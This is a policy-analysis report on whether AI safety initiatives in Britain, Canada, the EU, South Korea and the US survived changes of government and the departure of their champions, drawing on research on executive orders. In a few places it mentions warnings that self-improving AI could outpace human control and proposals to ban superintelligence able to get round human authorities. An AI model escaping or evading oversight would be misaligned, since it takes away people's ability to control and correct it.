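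The restriction soon eased. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, attributes the change to Narayan's lobbying. He cautioned in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

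This is the clearest case of American pressure outside the United States. British ministers wanted the institute to do more and had given it more money, but an office in Washington could still interrupt its work. Anyone scoring the institute's robustness would therefore need to include American politics in the scenarios.

### The British bill that never came

Legislation fared much worse. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", quoted in Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. The bill would oblige companies to submit models for government testing before deployment, something they had already agreed to do, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*.

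The date kept slipping:

- Ministers meant to bring a short bill to Parliament in autumn 2024, according to Computing's *IT Essentials*.
- In November 2024 Kyle promised legislation within the next year.
- In February 2025 the government put the bill off until the summer.
- In June 2025 Kyle replaced it with plans for a "comprehensive" AI bill in the next parliamentary session, which TechMarketView (2025) thought could mean a wait until May 2026.
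- On 13 May 2026 the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for a session, announced 37 bills. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) found no plan among them for further regulation of AI.

Many people blamed Trump for the delay to Britain's short AI bill. TechMarketView reported that ministers had delayed it to align with his administration, and because they feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Onwurah publicly raised the same worry about aligning with Trump, although she belongs to the governing party. On 27 February 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, stood beside Trump and said that Britain was seizing the opportunities of new technologies "instead of over-regulating" them, according to Kennedys' *The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*.

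The dates support only part of this explanation. The bill missed its first slot in autumn 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. Labour had wanted growth from AI since its first weeks in office, when it asked the technology investor Matt Clifford to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan. The plan appeared a week before Trump's inauguration. Sunak's government had expected regulators to use their enforcement powers on AI, whereas the plan encouraged them to promote innovation, according to Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*. So Labour had two conflicting aims, and Trump's return probably made it much easier to choose between them.

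### Britain under Burnham

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as British prime minister in July 2026, and Labour stayed in power. At first, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. He raised AI at the United Nations in September, but the larger change came at the end of November, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the AI Security Institute.

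The letter warned that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that systems able to improve themselves without people were much closer than before. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI abilities could advance faster than anyone's capacity to oversee and control them. Burnham read this conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

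He called for international agreement on four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that benefits the public. He wants G20 leaders to agree to a "Manchester Compact" along these lines in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

None of this amounts to the law Labour promised in 2024. At the start of December 2026, Downing Street's plans included a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but no bill on frontier AI. In October, Narayan promised to change the cyber bill to address "loss-of-control" risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI,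 replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers. She noted that even incident reporting might apply only to the services that suffer an attack.

The Labour backbencher Alex Sobel went further in September 2026, introducing a bill to ban "artificial superintelligence", which it defines as AI able to neutralise or get round human authorities and so seriously damage national security. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives this one little chance.

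Burnham's turn towards safety fits none of the three causes well. It came four months after he took office, against Washington's wishes, and was hardly a move towards faster growth. The attack and the institute's letter explain it better. If so, keeping the institute in 2024 meant that its staff were there to brief a later prime minister who had arrived with other priorities, an effect nobody could have scored at the time.

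### Canada's lapsed act

Canada's main AI bill failed because of parliamentary procedure. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of Bill C-27, a bill mostly about privacy that Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced in June 2022. The act would have required the people responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments to cover general-purpose AI as well.

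A committee was still reviewing the bill on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced that he would resign and that Parliament would be prorogued until late March. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session and, with it, any government bills that have not passed. The bill therefore lapsed without being voted down, two weeks before Trump took office.

Mark Carney, also a Liberal, became prime minister in March and won an election in April. The bill had died through an accident of timing, and Carney could have brought it back, but his government chose not to. His new AI minister, Evan Solomon, argued in June that Canada had put too much weight on warnings and regulation and should concentrate on AI's economic benefits.

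No law of similar scope took its place in 2025. Canada still had a voluntary code on generative AI from September 2023 and a safety institute that opened in November 2024 with a budget of 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. The institute can study risks but cannot require developers to address them.

### What the European Union kept and what it delayed

The European Union finished its AI Act before the June 2024 elections, which moved the European Parliament to the right. A new Commission (the EU's executive) took office in December with competitiveness as its main theme, but the turnover was only partial because Ursula von der Leyen remained its president.

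The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models, inform businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers of these models must:

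- test them, including by trying to break their safeguards
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- keep the models secure.

They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. European officials can therefore learn about a large model before its training ends. Of the surviving rules described so far, this one is closest to the early warning that the United States lost when Trump revoked Biden's order.

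In July 2025, dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause of the EU's AI Act, and the Commission refused. But on 19 November it proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would postpone other parts of the act. By March 2026 the member states had adopted their position and the Parliament was close to its own, according to Osborne Clarke. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

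| AI Act duty | Original date | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025 | Already in force |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus loosened the rules but also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The Commission's proposal did not change the 10^25 threshold. In August 2026, ITPro's *Reports* contrasted Britain's voluntary testing with European duties on testing and transparency that had come into effect.

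The EU kept the rules that matter most to people worried about catastrophic risk. But it delayed its rules on hiring software by 16 months, so people worried about unfair hiring would judge its record less favorably.

### South Korea's act outlasted a president

South Korea had the most dramatic political change of the four. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly impeached him on 14 December and passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and his opponent Lee Jae-myung won the presidency in June. The act still took effect on 22 January 2026, as planned.

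The act supports the AI industry and imposes duties on companies. Its safety duties require developers to identify and reduce risks and prepare for incidents, and a decree applies these duties to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. The act has survived a change of president, but its enforcement is still untested, since the government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

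The act likely survived because Lee's Democratic Party already held a majority in the assembly and had voted for the act before winning the presidency. The act's support for industry gave the new government another reason to keep it, since Lee wanted South Korea to become one of the world's leading AI powers.

### The summits after Bletchley

The international meetings changed their titles faster than any of the national policies. Each host chose a new one.

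| Place and date | Title | Declared aims | Signatories of the main statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | A shared understanding of risks from advanced AI | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU, without China |
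| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India but not the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Benefits for people, the planet and progress | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China |

The New Delhi declaration had many signatories, but that should not reassure anyone who wanted the Bletchley summit to lead to firm rules. The declaration was voluntary, and governments give up less by signing a more general text.

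The Trump administration cannot have caused the changes to the AI summits' titles. "Safety" was dropped in May 2024, when Sunak was co-hosting the Seoul summit and Biden was president. France had also chosen "Action" for its summit before Trump's election.

Trump's influence is easier to see at the Paris summit, where Vance attacked heavy regulation and the United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration. According to Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, commentators saw Britain's decision as part of an effort to stay close to Washington and avoid tariffs. The British government objected that the text was too vague about global governance and didn't adequately address national security. These explanations could both be true.

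Some of the scientific work continued under all four summit titles. Governments at Bletchley asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on AI safety, and he published full editions before the Paris and New Delhi summits. Kyle cited the first edition when he explained the institute's new name.

### The network of institutes and the US–China dialogue

Governments agreed in Seoul to link their safety institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which chaired it. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

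The network's new, longer name drops both "safety" and "institutes". By then the American and British members had removed "safety" from their own names, so the old name no longer described them. The United States stayed in the network, which suggests that it objected more to the vocabulary and the policy attached to it than to comparing test methods. A technical network has an advantage over a summit because its members can keep improving their tests without agreeing about regulation. But shared methods are of little use to an institute that cannot get access to the model, as the dispute of September 2026 showed.

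China never belonged to the network and has mainly dealt with the United States directly. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Another exchange is due by November. Beijing calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

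Trump agreed to the incident channel in the same week that he rejected worldwide regulation. The two positions are consistent, because an incident channel helps two rivals avoid a dangerous misunderstanding without limiting what either builds. The agreement also shows that Bletchley's aim of getting governments to talk to one another could survive in a form its hosts had not planned, as talks between two countries rather than 28.

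### What the dates support

The table compares the main changes with the nearest political change at home and with Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025.

| Change | Date | Political change at home | Trump's inauguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul summit drops "safety" from the title | May 2024 | None in South Korea or Britain | 8 months later |
| British bill misses its first slot | Autumn 2024 | A few months earlier | A few months later |
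| South Korea passes the AI Basic Act | 26 December 2024 | Impeachment 12 days earlier | 25 days later |
| Canada's bill lapses | 6 January 2025 | Prime minister announces resignation that day | 14 days later |
| Britain renames its institute | 14 February 2025 | 7 months earlier | 25 days earlier |
| EU proposes the Omnibus | 19 November 2025 | New Commission almost a year earlier | 10 months earlier |
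| Britain loses access to an American model | September 2026 | New prime minister 2 months earlier | 20 months earlier |

Changes of national government explain little of what happened to AI safety policy outside the United States. In Britain, Labour's manifesto promised more AI regulation than the Conservatives did, but Labour introduced none once in office. In Canada, the change of leader ended the parliamentary session, but the same party stayed in power and decided not to revive its AI bill. South Korea kept its AI law after both its president and its governing party changed.

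American pressure accounts for the access dispute and probably for some of the later delay to the British bill. The renaming of the institute also looks like a response to that pressure, since it came soon after Trump's inauguration and three days after Vance's speech. Kyle may have been giving Washington a more acceptable label without giving up much substance, because the institute had always worked on security and he kept loss of control within its remit. The evidence for the EU is mixed. Trump's officials disliked European technology rules, but the technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk duties were also late, which would have been a problem under any American president.

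Of the possible explanations, the turn towards growth fits the timing best. It was visible in Seoul in May 2024, in Labour's plans that July, and in September, when the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi warned that regulation was holding back Europe's technology companies. But the explanation is so broad that it is hard to prove wrong. Almost any government wants growth, and the same motive would have to explain outcomes as different as a dropped bill in Britain, a delayed law in the EU and a new law in South Korea.

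The stage each measure had reached when politics changed better distinguishes these cases. The EU and South Korea had passed their laws before new leaders took over, while the British and Canadian bills were unfinished. The same difference appears within the EU's act, where the duties on general-purpose models had been in force for three months when the Commission proposed its delays, and the duties it postponed had not yet begun. Four cases can't establish a rule, and wide support may explain both why some laws pass sooner and why they last longer. Still, a new government can let an unfinished bill lapse by doing nothing, but it needs a majority to remove a duty that companies already obey.

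## How much did these initiatives depend on individual politicians and officials?

A bill that has not passed needs someone to keep pushing it, and so does a new institute that was not established by law. In 2023 a small number of politicians and officials did much of this work, and most have since left their posts. If their initiatives depended on them personally, a robustness screen has to account for resignations and job changes as well as elections.

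### Policy entrepreneurs

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that a government acts on a problem only when officials see it as urgent, someone has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood favours action, all at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window, and it can close within months. A *policy entrepreneur* puts time, money or reputation into bringing the three conditions together while the window is open. A *political champion*, a politician or official whose personal effort drives an initiative, often plays this role from inside government.

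Sunak fits the description well. ChatGPT had made AI a public concern, experts already had proposals for testing models, and he wanted Britain to lead the international response. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, had to wait for a second opportunity. Governor Newsom vetoed his first AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was narrower and drew on advice from experts Newsom had convened after the veto. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

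An initiative that a champion started at a favorable moment may weaken when the champion leaves. Other people may have supported it only because of the timing, and its budget, staff and access to companies all need renewing later. A successor also gets little credit for someone else's project. But a champion who uses that moment to pass a law or hire a permanent staff may no longer be needed.

### A test for dependence

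To find out whether an initiative depended on its champion, one can ask whether its money, staff, mandate or meetings changed after the champion left, and whether they changed more than in similar bodies whose champion stayed. The comparison matters because budgets and mandates change for many reasons. Suppose that a body's budget falls by 30% in the year after its champion leaves, while the budgets of similar bodies fall by 20%. The part that might be due to the departure is

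(−30%) − (−20%) = −10 percentage points.

There are too few AI institutes to do this calculation properly, and no two are closely matched. The best substitute is to compare initiatives that shared a champion, or to look for initiatives that weakened while their champion stayed.

### Sunak and the British institute

Labour kept the AI Security Institute going after the change of government and gave it more money. By June 2026, the institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

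Sunak had also created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2023. Starmer kept the department for two years. Burnham, from the same party as Starmer, dissolved it and dismissed the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, when he took office on 20 July 2026, as The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* describes. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and received its extra £120 million three months later. Both bodies lost their founder when Sunak left office, so his departure can't explain why only the institute survived.

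One likely reason is that other people had taken over Sunak's role. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, has chaired the institute since it began in 2023. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Henry de Zoete, its director in September 2026, had been Sunak's AI adviser. Burnham also kept Kanishka Narayan, who had been AI minister since September 2025, and promoted him to attend Cabinet.

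The reorganisation, which resulted from a change of leader within one party, still carried risks. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Matt Clifford, who wrote Labour's AI plan, called the decision "a big mistake". Ball (2026) notes in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that opinion was divided because the old department had suffered from low morale and slow progress.

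### Raimondo, Buchanan and Kelly in Washington

Three people did much to build the American initiatives. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, announced the institute at Bletchley and later hosted the first meeting of the international network. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, was one of the main people behind Biden's executive order. Elizabeth Kelly worked on the order at the White House before becoming the institute's first director. Raimondo and Buchanan left with Biden on 20 January 2025, and Kelly left within weeks.

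These departures coincided with a change of president, party and policy, so on their own they provide little evidence of how much the initiatives depended on individuals. The institute and the compute reporting duty had largely the same champions and lost them at the same time, but only the duty ended immediately. The difference in their legal basis explains this better than anything about the three people.

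The departures of 2026 are more informative, because the party in power stayed the same. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reports that Chris Fall resigned as head of the center in July and that nobody gave a reason. The administration had already stopped the center from publishing assessments, so his resignation did not cause the halt. The removal of his predecessor, Collin Burns, preceded the halt and might have contributed to it, but White House distrust of the center could explain both.

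Howard Lutnick, who had given the center its new name and mandate, was commerce secretary throughout this period. He either could not or did not want to prevent the halt. Transformer reports that he seemed to have less influence than several White House figures over the decision to block Anthropic's models. Having its sponsor in office did not protect the center when other officials had more influence with the president.

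The center also gained some new supporters. Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles had no part in founding the institute, but in 2026 they became the main advocates of testing inside the White House. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects long quiet periods and then sudden interest in strengthening the center after "some scary thing happens". If he is right, a small institute that survives a quiet period can find new supporters when interest returns.

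### Breton and the European AI Act

Thierry Breton was the European commissioner responsible for the AI Act and promoted it more visibly than anyone else in the Commission. He resigned on 16 September 2024, about six weeks after the act entered into force, and said that von der Leyen had asked France to nominate someone else. His departure did not result from a change of governing party.

The duties on general-purpose models still began on schedule, almost 11 months after he left. He might have opposed the later delay to the high-risk duties, but one commissioner could not have decided it alone.

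The act had sponsors besides Breton. Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache led the negotiations for the European Parliament. Tudorache left Parliament in 2024, but Benifei kept his seat. National governments had also approved the text. By the time Breton resigned, the act depended more on officials to apply it than on a politician to defend it.

Canada provides a rough comparison with Breton's law, which outlasted his time in office. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister who introduced the bill containing Canada's AI act, stayed on as finance minister under Carney, but the government did not reintroduce the bill.

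### Wiener and Bores

San Francisco voters elected Wiener to the US House on 3 November 2026, and he will succeed Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker. His opponent, Connie Chan, also a Democrat, conceded the next day, when Wiener led 55% to 44% with about 57% of the vote counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. Pelosi had endorsed Chan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026).

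Alex Bores, the state assemblyman and lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for the US House on 23 June. With 87% of votes counted, Micah Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%. Much of the money in the race came from super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with a candidate's campaign. The amounts below come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

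| Spender | Main backers | Side | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capital firm a16z, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others | Against Bores | More than $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First network, which Anthropic funds indirectly | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back | Crypto executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people linked to AI safety and effective altruism | For Bores | $2.5 million |
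| Michael Bloomberg | Himself | For Lasher | At least $10 million |

Groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting Bores, over twice what Leading the Future spent against him. NDTV Profit gives a higher figure of $15 million for Public First alone. Employees of AI companies also gave more than $450,000 directly to his campaign.

The effect of this spending is unclear. Lasher had been the favourite from the start, endorsed by the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and by Governor Kathy Hochul. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the day before the vote. The attacks may have helped him by making him better known.

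The election result changed little for the RAISE Act. Hochul had signed the act and then endorsed its sponsor's opponent, so her support for the law did not depend on supporting him. The act takes effect the day after Bores's current Assembly term ends, and SB 53 will have been in force for a year when Wiener leaves the state Senate. It is too early to tell how either law will fare without its sponsor, though both will remain law unless legislators, Congress or a court intervene.

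A sponsor's presence doesn't necessarily protect a law, as a third case shows. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, also won a seat in the US House in November. Colorado had already replaced that law with a weaker one in May, so his move to Congress can't be the reason.

Leading the Future may have cared more about deterring other legislators from writing similar laws than about Bores's law itself. Transformer compares the campaign to the crypto industry's spending of more than $40 million against Ohio senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, which served as a warning to other candidates. The deterrent seems to have been weaker this time. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit, and voters elected Wiener and Rutinel less than five months after Bores lost.

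### Sacks after leaving office

As Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks wanted to remove regulatory barriers and treated China as a greater threat than any AI catastrophe. He gave up the post on 26 March 2026, saying that his time as a special government employee had run out, according to Reuters. He then became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers.

Sacks seems to have kept his influence after leaving his post. Two months after he left, he got the May order cancelled, to the surprise of Wiles and Bessent, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. He also pushed for the June order's clause on licensing, according to a source in Axios. Officials did move away from his position in April and May, when they began to plan reviews of new models, but Mythos explains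 this better than his departure does.

In September, David Sacks was still "a powerful outside adviser with direct access to the president", according to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026). He had also endorsed a midterm campaign operation of more than $100 million that aimed to punish candidates who favoured tougher regulation. In November, *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reported that two of the three directors of a group opposing AI regulation were senior executives at Sacks's investment company.

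Sacks didn't win every argument, as Trump still signed the June order and, in September, the accord on outside audits. Other people were also responsible for some of the victories for light-touch regulation. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator by speaking to Trump themselves. Some officials were unhappy with Sacks, so their anonymous accounts may exaggerate his role.

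Sacks's case shows that a test for dependence should use the date when a champion loses access to decision-makers, which may be much later than the date they resign. Sacks kept his access because Trump was still president. His task was also easier than Raimondo's or Sunak's, because one call can stop an order, at least for a while, but an institute needs people to defend its budget and its access to models every year.

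### Separating the champion from the party

Champions usually lose their posts when their party loses power, so it is hard to separate the effect of losing a champion from the effect of a change in the governing party. Raimondo left office as the Democrats lost power, and more detail about January 2025 cannot separate the two effects. Cases in which only the champion or only the governing party changed are more useful.

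| | Party in power changed | Party in power stayed |
|---|---|---|
| **Champion left** | Sunak, 2024: institute grew. Raimondo and Buchanan, 2025: reporting duty ended, institute continued | Breton, 2024: first duties began on time, others delayed later |
| **Champion stayed** | Hogarth, 2024: institute grew | Lutnick, 2026: center stopped publishing assessments |

The European Union has no single governing party, so Breton's place in the table is based on von der Leyen staying in charge. Hogarth and Sunak appear in different rows for the same institute because Sunak left and Hogarth stayed, which is a reason to be careful with the word "champion".

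Sriram Krishnan's departure is another partial test. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, he helped shape Trump's AI Action Plan and announced in June 2026 that he would leave the White House at the end of the month to start an outside institution on AI policy. In November, NIST still published the incident-response plans that the Action Plan had prompted. Agencies already had their instructions, so they could carry on without him.

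In these few cases, whether a champion stayed or left did not reliably determine how well an initiative held up. However, the sample is biased because it includes only initiatives that got far enough to be noticed, and initiatives probably depend most on one person before that point. Without Wiener, for example, California might have had no second bill after the veto.

### What reduces dependence

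Permanent staff can keep the technical work going while ministers and directors change. Paul Christiano stayed at the American center through several leaders, and Burnham's government inherited a large team at the British institute that was worth keeping. But staff can leave, and they can't publish a report that the White House wants to withhold.

Having several sponsors helps if they hold power in different institutions. The AI Act had backers in the Commission, the Parliament and national governments, so Breton's resignation removed only one of them. Bessent and Wiles, by contrast, depended on persuading the same president, and Sacks could undo months of their work by being the last to speak to him.

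Legislation offers the clearest protection against the departure of any one person, because a law stays in force without anyone renewing it. Transformer argues that writing the American center's role into law might also help it attract talent. But legislators can weaken a law even while its sponsor is still in the legislature, as they did in Colorado.

AI safety may be losing bipartisan support, which matters most when power changes hands. Basu reports that people inside AI companies fear that warnings about catastrophic risk will come to sound like opposition to Trump. Wiener will bring more experience of frontier AI law to Congress than almost any other member, but he is a progressive Democrat whom some on the far right detest. Republicans such as Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has proposed evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks and won re-election with Public First's support, may therefore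 do more than Wiener to make AI safety measures last.

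## What do studies of other policies show about what survives a change of government?

A handful of AI initiatives is too small a sample to show whether legal form, party or luck decided which of them lasted. Political scientists have studied larger samples of other policies, including about 6,500 US executive orders and more than 2,000 federal programmes. An analyst in 2023 could have used their results to identify Biden's executive order as the AI initiative most vulnerable to a change of government, but not to estimate how vulnerable it was.

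### The yearly risk that a policy ends

Much of this research uses *survival analysis*, a method familiar from medicine, where it measures how long patients live after a treatment. Applied to policy, it starts with all the policies in force at the beginning of a year and measures what share of them end during that year. That share is the yearly risk, which statisticians call the hazard. If the risks in successive years are h₁, h₂ and so on, the chance that a policy lasts n years is

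(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

Suppose an order faces a 1% risk in each of three years under the president who signed it, then a 20% risk in the first year of a successor who dislikes it. (Both figures are invented.) Its chance of lasting all four years is

0.99³ × 0.80 = 0.78.

Assuming a constant risk of 6% a year gives the same answer but obscures that almost all the risk falls in one year. Researchers can use survival analysis to look for such years by checking whether the risk rises when, for example, the other party takes office. They can also include policies still in force when a study ends, which a simple average of lifespans has to leave out.

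### Executive orders

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017), the political scientist Sharece Thrower applied this method to US executive orders from 1937 to 2013. Thrower separated an order's fixed features, such as its legal basis, from the political conditions that change around it. Presidents were more likely to revoke an order if they disagreed with the president who had signed it. Orders lasted longer if they had firm authority in a statute or were issued under divided government, when the president's opponents control at least one chamber of Congress.

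One explanation for the effect of divided government is that a president facing a hostile Congress writes a more moderate order, which gives a successor less to object to. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower also attributes the effect to the better quality and wider agreement that conflict between the branches can produce.

Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, extended the data to January 2021 and corrected errors, including 65 orders whose revocation the earlier data attributed to the wrong president. They also found that Thrower's statistical results were sensitive to the choice of control variables, which could make the main political effects positive, negative or too uncertain to tell which. The effect of disagreement between presidents was the most robust. Because of this sensitivity, they turned to the simpler question of whether a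 president revoked each order during the next full presidential term.

| Measure (leaving out ceremonial orders) | Result |
|---|---|
| Orders that no president ever revoked | 74% |
| Average chance of revocation in the next full term | 11% |
| Change in that chance if the next president is from the other party | About +4.5 percentage points |
| Change if the president's party also controlled Congress at the time of signing | About +3 percentage points |

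The share of orders never revoked is about 75% when ceremonial orders are included. One unusual order affects this figure a good deal. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 earlier orders at once, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. The White House described them as "obsolete or inactive", so the purge reversed very little policy. Leaving it out weakens Thrower's main results. It also changes the basic rate. Of roughly 1,600 revocations among 6,500 orders, those that remain are

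(1,600 − 360) ÷ 6,500 = 19%.

Until 1986, those 360 orders would have counted as lasting policies even though they no longer had any practical effect. The same is presumably true of some orders that survived the purge.

Presidents can amend executive orders as well as revoke them. According to *Between Two Fires*, presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, revoking 31% of the total and amending 21%, with some overlap. They were less likely to alter orders when they faced an opposing Congress or strong public disapproval.

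### Results that a successor cannot undo

Lowande and Poznansky were mainly interested in *outcome immutability*, the degree to which a policy's results stay in place even if a successor revokes it. They classed an order's outcomes as immutable if the order did at least one of these things:

- released something the government could not easily get back, such as land or secret information
- moved or altered property
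- assigned property or staff to a particular purpose.

Orders that delegated a power, set up an advisory group or asked for recommendations generally did not count.

Presidents eventually revoked 30% of the orders whose outcomes could be changed but only 21% of those whose outcomes could not, because revoking the latter achieves less. In 2015, for example, Barack Obama recalled certain military equipment from local police forces, including tracked armoured vehicles. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the Michigan National Guard had blown up the state's returned vehicles in target practice. His revocation pleased supporters without putting the equipment back into use.

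Past decisions that can't be undone can also keep a president from closing an institution. Obama ordered the closure of the Guantánamo Bay prison in his first week in office, but it was still open in July 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024). Part of the difficulty was that earlier officials had gathered little evidence fit for a trial, which a later president could not fix by order.

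The 9-point gap is an average based on a rough classification of the orders. The researchers classified 63% of them by searching their titles for set phrases, and assumed that agencies had carried out what each order required. They could not establish that a change of party matters less for immutable orders than for others, though the estimates were in that direction.

Immutable orders were the majority until the early 1950s, when presidents were still assigning a lot of public land, but they have made up only about one in five since Reagan. A survival rate calculated from 1937 onward therefore includes many orders of a kind that presidents now sign much less often.

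Biden's AI order would almost certainly count as mutable, since it mostly told agencies to collect reports, write guidance and propose rules. The guidance that agencies had already published was closer to immutable, because people would still know what it said even if a new president withdrew it.

### Laws and programmes

Thrower considers executive orders less durable than laws or regulations, but laws are not permanent either. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed the federal domestic programmes that Congress created between 1971 and 2003, which numbered 2,059 according to *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* (UChicago News). Congress was most likely to end, restructure or cut a programme when its party balance differed substantially from that of the Congress that created it. For example, terminations rose sharply in Reagan's first year.

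A discussion published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, puts the study's yearly risks in plain terms. In its first ten years, a programme has a 4% to 5% chance each year of being changed or ended, including a 1% chance of outright termination. About 15% of programmes are gone within 20 years. Over the first decade, these risks imply that

- between 0.95¹⁰ = 60% and 0.96¹⁰ = 66% of programmes survive unchanged
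- 0.99¹⁰ = 90% survive in some form.

If 85% of programmes are still running after 20 years, the yearly risk of termination in the second decade must average about 0.6%, well below the 1% in the first. Programmes may become safer with age because people come to rely on them, or the weakest may be terminated early, so that those remaining were sturdier from the start. Only the first explanation gives supporters of a new AI law reason to think that the law will become safer as it ages.

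Other studies examine whether the way Congress passes a law affects how long it lasts. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, argue that divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate when a law is passed affect how long its original terms last. They also expect complex and divisive laws to change sooner. *The roots of legislative durability* examined 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012. The most durable had gone through long deliberation, usually in several committees, and had not come to a vote in the last moments of a session. This is a correlation, and broad support may both allow time for a careful process and help a law last.

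Government agencies also close more often than people tend to think. The political scientist David Lewis points out that scholars long overlooked closures that followed a change of party in Congress or the White House. But a closed agency's work usually moves elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and trucking, it gave the remaining tasks to a new board within the Department of Transportation.

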